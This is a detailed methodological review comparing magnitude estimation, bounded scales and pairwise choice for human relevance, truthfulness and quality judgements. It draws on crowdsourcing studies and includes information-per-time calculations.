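The TREC assessors and the students agreed on 85 per cent of pairs, so the crowd matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other. Most of the disagreements involved neighbouring grades, which are hard to tell apart on any scale. Maddalena and colleagues also reread 34 documents on which the crowd and the students differed sharply. They thought the students were clearly wrong on 14 and the crowd on 9. For the other 11, the topic description was too vague to tell who was right.

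The study's design makes these results look a little better than they should. The researchers planted two documents of known quality in every batch. Workers who put these two in the wrong order, or who spent less than 20 seconds on any document, had to revise their work before they could finish. Just under 10 per cent of the batches failed one of these checks at least once before passing, and the researchers kept no data from batches that never passed. In a third of the batches, the planted documents were the only pair that the researchers could compare with the students' grades, so those workers had to agree with the students perfectly to finish. The researchers also counted equal scores for two documents as agreement with the experts.

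Maddalena and colleagues don't say whether the 92 per cent figure counts the planted pair once per topic or once per batch, so it is hard to tell how much the check raised the figure. Such checks are normal in crowdsourcing and would improve ratings in any format. But the figures come from people who had just passed a test on ordering documents, and an unchecked crowd would do worse.

Because workers saw the documents in random order, carry-over from one document to the next should mostly cancel out across each document's ten scores. In an earlier pilot with 33 documents, *Judging relevance using magnitude estimation* (Maddalena and Mizzaro, 2015) found that presentation order had a limited effect, if any. A session of eight documents is also too short for a worker's scale to drift far, and normalising each batch separately cancels any change in scale between batches.

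### How far the workers agreed with one another

Raters can agree on the order of items without agreeing on the ratios between them. To measure agreement on ratios, Maddalena and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Their version compares two scores by dividing the difference by the sum, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2. After geometric-mean normalisation, alpha was 0.323. The researchers call this "not perfect but reasonably high", which seems generous, though they note that they had no similar earlier study to compare it with.

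People can legitimately differ about what is relevant, but the spread of the scores suggests that this explains only part of the disagreement. For 57 per cent of the documents, the highest normalised score was less than eight times the lowest. For 181 documents it was roughly a hundred times the lowest or more, and for 23 documents at least 10,000 times. In 15 of those 23 cases, the workers seemed to be trying to follow the instructions. Some explained that, because they couldn't give a zero, they had picked an arbitrary tiny number for an off-topic document. In the other eight, the scores bore no relation to the reasons workers gave for them.

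Workers also preferred familiar numbers, as people do when they judge lengths and areas. They used 1, 2, 5 and 10 especially often, followed by the other single digits and the multiples of ten up to 100. Normalisation hides this preference, because the researchers divide each worker's numbers by a different amount, but the rounding errors remain.

Maddalena and colleagues doubted that everyone followed the instruction to judge each document as a ratio of the last. One worker gave two documents 54 and 76, which implies that the second was 1.407 times as relevant, and nobody can judge relevance that finely. So the researchers counted the batches in which every score formed a ratio of one significant figure, such as 2 or 0.3, with some earlier score. Only 51 per cent of batches met this test, or 68 per cent when ratios of two significant figures, such as 1.5, were allowed.

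This test can't reliably identify who was thinking in ratios. A worker who treats the task as marks out of ten and writes 10, 5 and 10 passes without considering a ratio, while one who carefully judges a document to be one and a half times as relevant as the last fails the stricter version. Maddalena and colleagues argue that imprecise ratios may not matter in practice, since the scores agreed well with other judgements. That is true for researchers who want only the order of the documents, but they could have used an easier format.

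### Real differences in opinion, or different habits with numbers?

The strongest argument for magnitude estimation concerns the gaps between scores. Maddalena and colleagues divided each worker's score for the planted good document by the same worker's score for the planted poor one. The median ratio was 5, but individual ratios ranged from barely above 1 to the thousands. They take this spread as evidence that relevance rises more steeply for some people than for others. A scale with four fixed grades can't show this, because the researcher decides in advance what each grade is worth.

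The gaps between ratings matter for evaluating search engines, because many measures of search quality give each document a value and add up the values near the top of the results. Maddalena and colleagues calculated two such measures for 129 systems, first with TREC's two grades as the values and then with the magnitude estimates. They used only the batches that agreed best with TREC's ordering, so that any change would come mainly from the size of the gaps. The two rankings of the systems had a correlation of 0.68 on one measure (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is identical) and 0.22 on the other, where only a fifth of the systems in the leading group stayed there.

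Magnitude estimation therefore gives a different answer about which search engine is best, but it is less clear that the answer is better. If one person writes 10 and 50 for two documents and another writes 10 and 500, they may value the documents differently, or they may only use numbers differently. Loudness experiments give a reason to suspect the second explanation, because people with normal hearing show similarly large differences when they rate the same tones. Normalisation can't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't change the ratios between each worker's ratings. Separating them would require other evidence of how much each worker valued the documents, such as which results they chose to keep reading, and the experiment didn't collect any.

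The workers' scores also contain less fine detail than the method allows. When a batch contained one document that the students had graded highly relevant and another they had graded merely relevant, the median ratio between the two scores was 1.00, so a typical worker did not rate the better document any higher. The average ratio for the same pairs was 48, because a few workers scored one document thousands of times as high as the other.

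### Cost and number of raters

The study cost about $1,700, or 3 cents per score. A quarter of the scores went to the planted documents, so each score for the other documents cost about 4 cents. Maddalena and colleagues mention an earlier study that paid about 10 cents per document for five ordinary relevance grades, or 2 cents each. These prices depend more on what the researchers chose to pay than on how hard the format is. Workers spent an average of 78 seconds per document, so a batch took over ten minutes and paid 20 cents, little more than a dollar an hour.

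The number of raters needed per document is a better guide to cost. Maddalena and colleagues calculated that about seven raters would be enough to estimate a document's average score to within 2 points with 95 per cent confidence. Their formula gives four at that confidence level and seven at 99 per cent, which is the level that fits the rest of their table. A margin of 2 points is wide when most normalised scores fall between about 2 and 15, and halving it takes 16 raters at 95 per cent confidence. So a few raters can separate a good document from a useless one, but fine distinctions, the main reason for using an open scale, take several times as many.

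### The same documents on a slider

Kevin Roitero's doctoral thesis, *Cheap IR Evaluation*, comes closest to a controlled comparison of magnitude estimation with a bounded scale. Crowd workers judged the same 4,269 documents in batches of eight, for the same pay and with nearly the same checks, but they used a slider from 0 to 100. The article that first reported the experiment, *On Fine-Grained Relevance Scales*, argues that magnitude estimation isn't natural for people who are used to five-star ratings online. The slider was meant to keep most of the freedom of an open scale while giving everyone the same endpoints.

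Workers used the slider crudely, moving it to 0 or 100 for 41 per cent of their answers, and 60 per cent of all answers were multiples of ten. Even so, their slider scores agreed better with the TREC assessors than the magnitude estimates did, however many of the eight documents the researchers counted and for any number of workers per document from one to ten. The measure of agreement counted ties as failures, which should have put the slider at a disadvantage because so many answers were at the two ends. Workers also agreed more with one another on the slider.

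One reason may be that slider scores needed no normalisation. A simple average of the raw scores worked best, and scores from different topics can be compared directly. Magnitude estimates have to be corrected first, and the correction assumes that each worker saw documents of similar quality. The comparison isn't a true experiment, though, because different workers took part at different times and were not randomly assigned to a format.

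In the thesis, Roitero also tests the main argument for an open scale, that raters never run out of numbers. In 31 per cent of slider judgements, workers repeated a 0 or 100 they had already given in the same batch, so they could have run out of room. Many of them probably meant to give the same score twice. To estimate how many didn't, Roitero checked whether the other workers' average scores, or the magnitude estimates, put the later document further towards that end of the scale than the earlier one. The slider had restricted 15 per cent of judgements by the first test and 9 per cent by the second. Most of the repeated scores were 0s, and a researcher who wants to find good documents seldom needs to know which of two irrelevant ones is worse. Roitero acknowledges that the problem would grow in longer sessions.

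Magnitude estimation may have had one practical advantage over the slider. Workers went back to an earlier document in 115 of 7,059 batches with magnitude estimation, compared with 295 of 7,059 with the slider. According to the thesis, slider users may have had more trouble finding the right value. But workers may also have been reluctant to change a magnitude estimate, because changing one number in a chain of ratios means rethinking the numbers that follow it.

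The two formats also produced different gaps between grades. On the slider, the largest step was from irrelevant to marginally relevant documents. With magnitude estimation, the larger steps came at the top. Stevens found the same contrast between rating scales and magnitude estimates for loudness. The thesis counts the difference in the slider's favour, because the students' instructions treated even marginal relevance as a substantial step up from none. Maddalena and colleagues could equally argue that the open scale reveals a gap at the top that the slider's upper limit compresses. The experts' grades can't settle this, because they give only an order, not the sizes of the gaps.

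### Time per judgement

The thesis also compares judging times, which differed little. Across all the batches, slider users were slightly faster for the first five documents, and magnitude estimation was faster overall from the sixth. Apart from the first document, the gap was about 5 seconds on judgements that took 50 to 100 seconds. Roitero suggests that typing a number may be quicker than dragging a slider, especially on a phone.

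In their first batches, however, workers using magnitude estimation lost more time on the first document than other workers did, and they had not caught up by the eighth. This fits the idea that people have to set up a scale before they can use it, but only once. The extra time still matters, because nearly a third of the workers in the original study did only one batch.

These studies don't show that the two formats are equally demanding. Reading took up most of the time, and reading is the same in both. Because of the 20-second minimum, the times also don't show how quickly a worker could have dismissed an irrelevant document. Maddalena and colleagues write that this minimum applied to all eight documents, but *Cheap IR Evaluation* says it applied to at least six. Neither study gave workers a second task or asked how hard the judging had felt, so the only evidence of effort is time, which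 is a weak measure of it.

Magnitude estimation did better in a later comparison. Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro (2021), in *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments*, compared crowd judgements on scales of two, four and 100 levels with magnitude estimates. All four formats agreed with the experts to a similar degree. Workers agreed more with one another on the finer scales, which also gave more similar rankings of search systems. So a large crowd can produce reliable relevance judgements in almost any format, including magnitude estimation, but this gives a researcher little reason to prefer magnitude estimation to a format that workers already know.

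### True, false and how many times truer

The same researchers have also used magnitude estimation for fact-checking. It seems a less natural fit there because truth has an upper limit, unlike the usefulness of a document.

In *How Many Truth Levels?* (2018), Roitero, Demartini and colleagues had ten crowd workers judge each of 60 political claims, which experts had sorted into six levels from outright lie to true. The workers scored the claims either on a 0 to 100 scale or by magnitude estimation, and the two sets of scores agreed with the experts' ordering about equally well.

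Agreement between workers depended on how the researchers measured it. For magnitude estimation, Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero, which would mean no agreement, but another index, phi, was about 0.8. The researchers explain that alpha can fall to zero even when people do agree. The correlation between the two formats was only 0.42, so they ranked individual claims quite differently. Because there were only ten claims at each level, the researchers drew no conclusion about which format was better.

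In *The Magnitude of Truth*, Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with 120 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Two hundred workers practised on three lines, then each judged eight claims by magnitude estimation, after searching for evidence on every one. Ten workers judged each claim. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier study that used the same claims and procedure with PolitiFact's six labels.

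| Measure | Six labels, single workers | Magnitude estimation, single workers | Six labels, ten workers combined | Magnitude estimation, ten workers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on true or false | 65% | 63% | 83% | 80% |
| Correct on all six levels | 29% | 24% | 37% | 32% |
| Average error, in levels | 1.35 | 1.66 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pairs in the same order as the experts | 56% | 58% | 81% | 79% |

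Single workers made clearly larger errors with magnitude estimation than with the six labels, and they agreed with one another about half as much (an alpha of 0.15, against 0.29). Combining ten workers' ratings removed most of the difference. Soprano and colleagues write that none of the gaps remained significant after combining, but their table marks the six labels' small advantage in ordering as significant.

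In simulations of smaller groups, the six labels agreed better with the experts for up to three workers per claim, and the two formats agreed equally well from four onwards. Seven workers were enough for either format. This is useful for planning because a project that pays for only one or two judgements per item can't average out the noise.

### What happened to the ratios

Soprano and colleagues had to convert open-ended numbers into scores they could compare with six labels. They subtracted each worker's lowest number, divided the result by the difference between that worker's highest and lowest numbers, and multiplied by five, so that every worker's scores ran from 0 to 5. They used this method instead of geometric-mean normalisation.

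This doesn't preserve the ratios, although they write that it does. A worker who scores three claims 10, 20 and 40 ends up with 0, 1.67 and 5. The third score was twice the second and is now three times it, and the first is now zero, so no other score can be a multiple of it. A worker who writes 1, 2 and 3 and another who writes 101, 102 and 103 get identical scores, though their ratios are very different. Only the relative sizes of the differences survive, so the result is at best an interval scale, and we can't learn from the study whether people can judge ratios of truthfulness.

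The zeros also ruined the geometric mean, the usual way of combining magnitude estimates. If just one of the ten workers thought a claim was the least true of their batch, its geometric mean became zero. The geometric mean correctly classified only 57 per cent of claims as true or false, and its agreement with the experts was worse than chance. The researchers chose an average that gives more weight to workers who agree with the others, because it scored best on nearly all their measures. They made that choice using the same 120 claims, so the 80 per cent in the table is probably slightly too high.

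Soprano and colleagues argue that magnitude estimation still captures shades of truth that six labels miss. Their main evidence is that workers saw little difference between the three false levels, or between "mostly true" and "true", while "half true" stood apart in the middle. But this means that workers' magnitude estimates did not reliably differ between "false" and "mostly false". The scores also look like answers on a familiar scale. Six in ten workers kept all their scores between 1 and 100, and a third of the scores were multiples of 5.

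Soprano and colleagues ended each session with four questions about how usable the workers had found the method, but they did not publish the answers and list their analysis as future work. They report that the whole task took 19 minutes on average but give no time for the six labels. Of the 332 people who started, 103 gave up and 29 failed the checks, a rate they describe as normal for tasks of this kind. The largest recent study therefore leaves open whether workers find magnitude estimation harder than choosing a label, which is the biggest gap in the crowdsourcing evidence.

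The two fullest accounts of these scales also disagree about how well magnitude estimation matches expert judgements. Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro reported in 2021 that all formats agreed with the experts to a similar degree. But Soprano and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, cite that paper as showing that magnitude estimation tends to agree less well with experts than coarser scales do. The thesis and the single-worker results on political claims both somewhat support this less favourable conclusion.

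### Generated text, side by side

To reduce the memory demand on raters, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser combined magnitude estimation with ranking in *RankME* (2018). Crowd workers scored several systems' generated texts for the same input relative to one another, instead of scoring each text by itself. The researchers reported that this made the ratings significantly more reliable and consistent than those from traditional methods.

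According to the step analysis, this layout should help because workers who can see all the texts and their scores don't have to remember them and can adjust the scores until they are consistent. Workers still have to judge how many times better one text is than another. But raters could also use stars or a slider on texts shown side by side, so the gain is at least as much evidence for the layout as for the open-ended numbers.

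A year later, in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh compared several formats for judging dialogue systems' replies. Ratings on continuous scales, including RankME's, were more consistent than ratings on a conventional scale or rankings of the replies. People who had never taken part in such a study were more consistent than those who had, and people who took longer were more consistent than those who worked faster.

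These results look more favourable to magnitude estimation than those from linguistics, where a five-point scale was more consistent. The difference may be due to the material, since several replies to the same message are much easier to compare than unrelated sentences, and a rater who can see all the replies relies far less on a private scale. Both studies predate today's language models, whose answers are often too long to fit side by side on one screen, so raters again have to remember some of what they are comparing.

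## Pairwise choice against scores: time, agreement and information per judgement

Raters making pairwise choices don't have to remember earlier ratings or make up their own scale, as they do in magnitude estimation, but they must read two items for each answer. Pairwise choice has to produce much better answers to be worth the extra reading, so time matters as much as agreement.

Langsford and colleagues compared choices between sentences with magnitude estimates of sentences, and found that choices between matched sentences were more consistent. Most other studies have compared choices with grades, stars or sliders, so they provide only indirect evidence about magnitude estimation. An exception is *Pairwise Crowd Judgments* by Yang, Moffat and Turpin (2018), in which crowd workers chose between two documents and also gave each a number in proportion to its relevance.

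### How long a judgement takes

Rating formats differ in speed even when people judge one item at a time. In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen (2011) had 348 people rate films and product reviews online with a "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars and a 100-point slider. To measure mental effort more directly, they also gave people a second task, which was to click a button in the corner of the screen when they noticed it slowly turning red.

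| Format | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Seconds to click the red button | Liking, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Like" button | 3.1 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Thumbs up or down | 3.9 | 15.5 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Five stars | 4.1 | 16.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Slider | 5.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

Finer scales took longer, although the overall difference between thumbs and stars was small and could have been due to chance. The slider took 31 per cent longer than thumbs for films, which people can judge from memory, but only 10 per cent longer for reviews, which they had to read. These times are averages over all the items on a page, including skipped ones. People skipped more items with the finer scales, so the true gap per rating is probably a little wider.

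In the second task, people reacted faster with the "like" button than with the other formats, but the differences among thumbs, stars and the slider could be due to chance. The task was a coarse measure because the button people had to react to took four seconds to turn red. People preferred stars, although stars were slower than thumbs or a "like", so the preferred format isn't necessarily the one that takes the least effort. The experiment didn't test open-ended numbers or comparisons between two items.

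Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, measured how long crowd workers took to grade web pages and to choose between pairs of the same pages, using 12 search queries with 12 pages each. Some workers graded single pages as not relevant, relevant or highly relevant. Others saw two pages and picked the more relevant one, with or without the option of calling them equal. Workers had to click a button before the answer options appeared, so the researchers could separate reading time from choosing time.

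Workers took 2.6 seconds on average to decide on a grade, 1.8 to make a choice without ties and 2.1 to make a choice with ties. Hui and Berberich conclude that choices without ties are faster, but none of these differences reached the usual level of significance. Workers may also have decided while still reading, which would have been recorded as reading time. Total time was clearly shorter for grades, at 24 seconds against 34 for a choice without ties and 32 for one with them. A pair took only about 1.4 times as long as a single page, perhaps because workers met the same pages in several pairs. According to Hui and Berberich, each choice instead took 40 per cent less time than a grade in an earlier experiment with six trained judges.

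Yang and colleagues used this kind of repetition deliberately. They gave workers 12 pairs made from eight news documents, and one document stayed on the screen from each pair to the next. For every pair, workers picked the more relevant document, said whether each one was relevant, and gave each a number to show how their relevance compared. The number could be any positive value, or zero for an irrelevant document. Yang reports in her thesis that workers took about 60 seconds per pair to answer all three questions. In separate tasks with the same pairs, workers took about 40 seconds for the choice alone and 42 for the relevance question alone.

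Nobody timed the ratio question alone. If the times simply add up, it took at most about 20 seconds, because answering all three questions took about 20 seconds longer than only choosing, and the relevance question accounts for some of that difference. At the end, workers were asked which methods they liked. About 51 per cent named the choice and 55 per cent the relevance question, but only 25 per cent named the ratio question, which came last for all nine search topics. Yang suggests that it is harder and takes longer because workers have to think of a number and type it. These workers had both documents in view and no earlier number to recall, so forgetting can't explain why so few liked it.

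In the image-caption study by Minni and colleagues, eight people took 10.2 seconds on average to rate a caption from 1 to 5. They took 9.5 seconds to compare two captions, whether these described the same image or different ones. Minni and colleagues write in the abstract that comparing was faster, but they report no significant advantage in the paper. The gap is largely due to one participant, who averaged 18 seconds per rating. Without that person, rating took 9.0 seconds, and comparing took 8.9 for different images and 9.1 for the same image. Comparing therefore took about as long as rating, although it involved about twice the reading. Participants said that they often reread a caption to decide what a 3 or a 4 meant, and that they did not need to do this when comparing.

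Minni and colleagues expect the time advantage of comparisons to grow when judging takes more thought. They cite an experiment by Bethi and colleagues (2026) in which rating a painting took 27 seconds and comparing two took 10. For long texts, ratings are likely to be faster, because reading takes up most of the time and a comparison doubles the reading.

### Letting raters see their earlier answers

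If scores suffer because raters forget how they scored earlier items, a designer can keep the scores and show raters those items. *Exploring the Design Space of Rating Interfaces* (2012) tested this idea with films. The researchers first interviewed seven people and watched them rate things on ordinary websites. All seven justified at least one rating by mentioning another item. One gave a film a 6 because she thought it fell between two films she had rated 5 and 8, and closer to the first. Another changed her rating of one film after rating a second.

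The researchers then built a star scale that also showed the last film the person had rated at each level. They compared it with plain stars, with a ranked list into which people dragged each new film, and with a series of pairwise choices that placed the new film in the list. Seeing their earlier ratings helped people rate more accurately without slowing them down, and they appreciated it. Many still preferred a simple design, and people differed a good deal in which design suited them. None of the designs used magnitude estimation, but showing earlier items with their numbers should help even more there, since the rater needs both to work out a ratio.

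Showing raters reference examples for each score doesn't give everyone the same scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts who scored paintings could look at a panel of reference paintings for each score at any time, but the average scores of the strictest and most generous experts still differed by more than a point.

The evidence that choices avoid memory problems is also weaker than the argument that they do. In *Rating or comparing?*, Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu (2026) were concerned that people change their standard as they see more items, or recall earlier answers to stay consistent. They showed 36 people 58 videos of falling objects, some of which behaved in ways their material would not allow. People rated how expected each outcome was, and in a separate block chose the more expected of two outcomes.

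Gaudreau and colleagues found, contrary to their predictions, that pairwise choices and ratings were about equally reliable when they compared results from different parts of the group. The scores from the two formats were strongly correlated, and choices separated the normal videos from the odd ones only slightly better. They did not vary how much people had to remember, so the result doesn't show whether memory affected the ratings. It suggests that a rating scale may work nearly as well as pairwise choice for short, vivid items.

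### Do raters agree more when they choose?

Raters usually agree more on choices than on scores, but the size of the advantage depends on how researchers measure it. In the table, kappa measures agreement and equals 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Study | Measure | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and Berberich | Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.17 | 0.50 without ties, 0.25 with ties |
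| Hui and Berberich | Agreement with TREC's assessors (kappa) | 0.28 | 0.53 without ties, 0.42 with ties |
| Minni and colleagues | Two raters put a pair in the same order | 85% | 95% for different images, 90% for the same image |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Each expert's ranking against the group's (correlation) | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Agreement on single pairs (kappa) | 0.31 | 0.37 |

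Allowing ties removed much of the benefit of pairwise choice for Hui and Berberich's workers. Their figure of 0.17 for grades is also strict, because it counts "relevant" against "highly relevant" as a complete disagreement. Merging those two grades raised it to 0.27, slightly above the figure for choices with ties. Workers disagreed mainly about what counts as a tie. On the question of whether two pages were equal or not, kappa was only 0.07, barely better than chance.

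TREC's assessors had given the same grade to both pages in more than a quarter of the pairs, and a worker without a tie option could not agree with that. To compare workers with the assessors, Hui and Berberich assumed that workers would have been right on half of these pairs, as if by guessing. This seems fair, and the advantage of choices is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on the assumption.

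Much of the high agreement in the caption study comes from easy questions. When the captions belonged to different images, their average scores in the original dataset differed by 2.6 points on a five-point scale, and almost anyone can see a gap that large. For captions of the same image, the average gap was 1.2 points and agreement was lower. Each person also answered only ten questions in each format, so one unusual participant could move the averages by several points.

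The aesthetics study is the most careful of the three. Fifteen experts, five for each kind of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They first scored the paintings from 1 to 5, then compared them in pairs after a two-day break. They agreed with each other more when choosing than when scoring in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be wider for more subjective qualities. However, the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that this affected the results.

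A larger problem is that the experts worked far longer on the choices. Each expert scored each painting once per quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons. A ranking based on 24 answers per painting should be steadier than one based on a single score out of five, even if choosing is no easier. To compare the formats more fairly, the researchers turned each expert's scores into choices and measured agreement on single pairs. Agreement was still higher for the original choices, at 0.37 against 0.31, but the gap was much smaller than the difference in the number of answers would suggest.

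The researchers call the advantage of pairwise choice intrinsic to the format, but they never compared the two formats for an equal amount of time. The 15 experts spent roughly 7 hours in total on scores and 108 hours on choices, or about half an hour and seven hours each. One expert's choices gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' choices. Three experts' scores, which took less than an hour and a half in total, correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. Three experts out of five resemble the whole group more than one does, so these figures exaggerate the case for scores. Even so, anyone paying by the hour would probably do better to hire a few more raters to give scores.

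### Turning choices into scores

A set of choices is not yet a score for each item. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a positive strength. If A and B stand for the strengths of two items, the chance that a rater prefers the first is:

P = A / (A + B)

Two items of equal strength each win half the time. If one is twice as strong as the other, it wins two times out of three, and if it is nine times as strong, it wins 90 per cent of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

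Suppose raters prefer the first text to the second in 8 of 10 comparisons, and the second to the third in 6 of 10. The strengths are then in the ratio 6 to 1.5 to 1, and the model predicts that the first text would beat the third 86 per cent of the time, although nobody compared them. A researcher can check the prediction by asking raters to compare those two texts. If the third text often wins, a single strength per text is too simple a description of the raters' preferences.

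Multiplying all the strengths by ten changes none of the predictions, so only the ratios between strengths matter. The model therefore produces a scale that resembles Stevens's ratio scale, although raters never have to judge a ratio. But these ratios describe how reliably one item beats another, which depends on how much raters waver and disagree as well as on quality. If everybody notices a spelling mistake in one of two texts, the other may win 95 per cent of the time. Its strength is then 19 times as high, though nobody would call it 19 times as good.

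The aesthetics study used a version that also allows for ties, which are most likely between items of equal strength. The researchers also ranked the paintings with the Elo method, best known from chess, in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser.

Both methods need enough comparisons. An item that wins every comparison has no finite strength in the Bradley–Terry model, because a higher strength always fits the data better. This is common when there are few comparisons. If 100 texts were equally good and each appeared in five comparisons, about three would win all five by luck, and another three would lose all five. Researchers deal with this by pulling extreme strengths towards the middle or by fixing the strengths of a few items in advance. If two groups of items are never compared with each other, the choices can't show which group is better.

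### Spending the same time on scores and on choices

Suppose a researcher has 100 texts and wants raters to see each one five times. Scoring them takes 500 judgements, which at 10 seconds each is 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. If a comparison takes 20 seconds because raters have to read two texts, the same time allows 250 comparisons. Each one uses two texts, so every text again appears five times. The raters read the same amount either way, but scoring produces twice as many answers.

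A choice between two texts carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. Putting 100 texts in their exact order takes about 525 bits, so 250 choices can't do it even if raters never make a mistake. A score out of five can carry up to 2.3 bits, and 500 scores up to about 1,160. Magnitude estimates have no such limit. But scores carry much less than their maximum when raters use the numbers inconsistently.

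The better use of the time therefore depends on how much error the scores contain. The Bradley–Terry model can be derived by assuming that a rater's impression of an item varies around its true strength, and that the rater picks the item that makes the stronger impression. Under this model, the impressions have a standard deviation of 1.28 on a natural-log scale. If a rater could write down each impression as a score without adding error, the average of five scores would have a standard error of 1.28 / √5, or about 0.57.

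The information that one comparison gives about an item's strength is P × (1 − P), where P is the item's chance of winning. This is highest, at 0.25, when the two items are evenly matched. Five such comparisons against opponents of known strength leave an error of 1 / √(5 × 0.25), or about 0.89. This error is larger than that of the five perfect scores because a choice doesn't record how much stronger one impression was, and because the impression of the opponent varies too.

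Real scores contain extra error because raters have to turn an impression into a number. In this example, choices catch up with scores when the total error of a single score reaches 2.0, about 1.6 times the error of an impression. At that point, turning impressions into numbers adds more error than the variation in the impressions themselves.

That threshold depends on how long each kind of judgement takes, so the table repeats the calculation with the times from the experiments. For the aesthetics study, each time is the total hours divided by the number of paintings or pairs the experts judged, and it covers judging all five qualities.

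| Source of the times | Seconds per score | Seconds per choice | Score error at which choices catch up, as a multiple of impression error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 10 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Hui and Berberich, choices without ties | 24 | 34 | 1.3 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | 34 | 42 | 1.2 |
| Minni and colleagues | 10.2 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Bethi and colleagues | 27 | 10 | 0.7 |

With the times from Bethi and colleagues, choices give more information per unit of time than scores do, even if the scores add no error. With the times from Minni and colleagues, choices give more once the scores add a little error. If reading takes up nearly all the time, as with long documents, scores can be considerably noisier and still give more information than choices. The calculation overstates the information from choices, because in practice the researcher doesn't know the opponents' strengths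 in advance and many pairs are uneven. A comparison that one item wins 90 per cent of the time carries about a third as much information as one between equals.

Magnitude estimates are more likely than five-point ratings to be so noisy that pairwise choices give better results, since Langsford and colleagues found them less consistent. But no experiment has given raters equal time for magnitude estimation and pairwise choice and compared the remaining errors.

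Shah and colleagues (2014) compared the two methods mathematically and with crowd workers in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They found that choices were typically faster and less noisy than scores but usually carried less information. Choices gave better estimates on tasks where their noise was low enough to make up for this. This agrees with the calculation above, and means that a researcher has to measure the noise and time for each task, for instance in a small pilot.

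*How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to measure the information in a rating. Users rate the same films twice, and the researcher calculates how much the first rating reveals about the second. This gives a minimum for how much each rating reveals about what the person really likes, and dividing it by the time per rating gives bits per second. Earlier research had indicated that coarse scales such as thumbs take less time, but Kluver and colleagues found that ratings on these scales are less useful for predicting what people will like, so the quickest format isn't necessarily the most efficient. The method assumes that people's tastes don't change between the two ratings and that they don't remember their first answer. If they do remember it, a format can seem more informative than it is.

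Yang's thesis tests more directly whether ratio numbers add anything to choices. She used each type of answer to evaluate 123 search systems and counted how many of the 7,503 possible pairs of systems differed significantly. She found significant differences in 3,650 pairs using choices, 3,587 using ratio numbers, 3,561 using relevant-or-not answers and 3,226 using TREC's official relevance labels. The ratios therefore did no better than the choices on this test, and they matched the order of documents in the earlier magnitude estimates only slightly more often, at 82 per cent of pairs against 81 per cent for choices.

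This doesn't prove that ratios are useless. Workers' numbers had to agree with their choices, and each document got dozens of judgements, enough for choices alone to reveal fine differences. A project with few judgements per document might gain more from the numbers, but their noise would also affect its results more.

Best-worst choice can give more information than pairwise choice for the same reading time. There are 12 ways to pick the best and the worst of four items, so each answer can carry up to 3.6 bits. If raters take 40 seconds over four texts, they can give 125 answers in 5,000 seconds, or up to about 450 bits, against 250 for pairwise choices. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared this method with a rating scale for judging how positive or negative words and short phrases are. With the same total number of answers, best-worst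 choice was significantly more reliable. But each best-worst answer covers several items, so the same number of answers does not take the same amount of time. Four words take almost no time to read, but raters who compare four long texts have to remember the first while they read the last.

### Cycles, missing pairs and missing levels

A set of 100 items has 4,950 possible pairs, and comparing them all once at 20 seconds each would take 27.5 hours. The 250 comparisons in the example cover about 5 per cent of the pairs. Hui and Berberich paid the same amount per page read for every format. Grading the pages cost them about $9, while collecting choices without ties for every pair of the same pages cost $62.

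Researchers can avoid most of this work if the choices are transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A sorting procedure can then put 100 items in order with fewer than 600 choices, because it never asks about a pair whose order follows from earlier answers. However, one wrong answer can put an item in the wrong half of the list, and the procedure may never return to the pair that would reveal the mistake.

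Choices without ties are close to transitive. Hui and Berberich combined the answers of at least three workers for each pair, and 96 per cent of all sets of three pages were consistent. Random choices would make 75 per cent consistent, since only two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs form a cycle. In the aesthetics study, between 0.1 and 4.5 per cent of one expert's sets of three paintings violated transitivity. Cycles can also arise when every rater is consistent. If one person ranks three texts A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This can easily happen with texts that are good in different ways.

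In Hui and Berberich's data, only 75 per cent of the sets of three were consistent when workers could choose a tie, against 48 per cent if they had picked among the three answers at random. The inconsistency came from the ties, since 98 per cent of sets with no tie were consistent, but only 32 per cent of those with two or more. A and B may seem equal, and so may B and C, while A is visibly better than C because two small differences have added up. A sorting procedure that treats ties as exact equality will therefore make many mistakes.

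Yang found that, on average, 2 per cent of the documents a worker judged were involved in contradictory choices, while the worker changed their mind about the relevance of 11 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so they don't clearly favour choices. Workers answered the relevance question three times for each document, which gave them several chances to contradict themselves. They saw each pair only once, and many of the sets of 12 pairs gave them few chances to contradict themselves by forming a cycle. When TREC's assessors had given both documents in a pair the same label, workers picked the one on the left 52 per cent of the time, a small bias that random placement spreads evenly over the documents.

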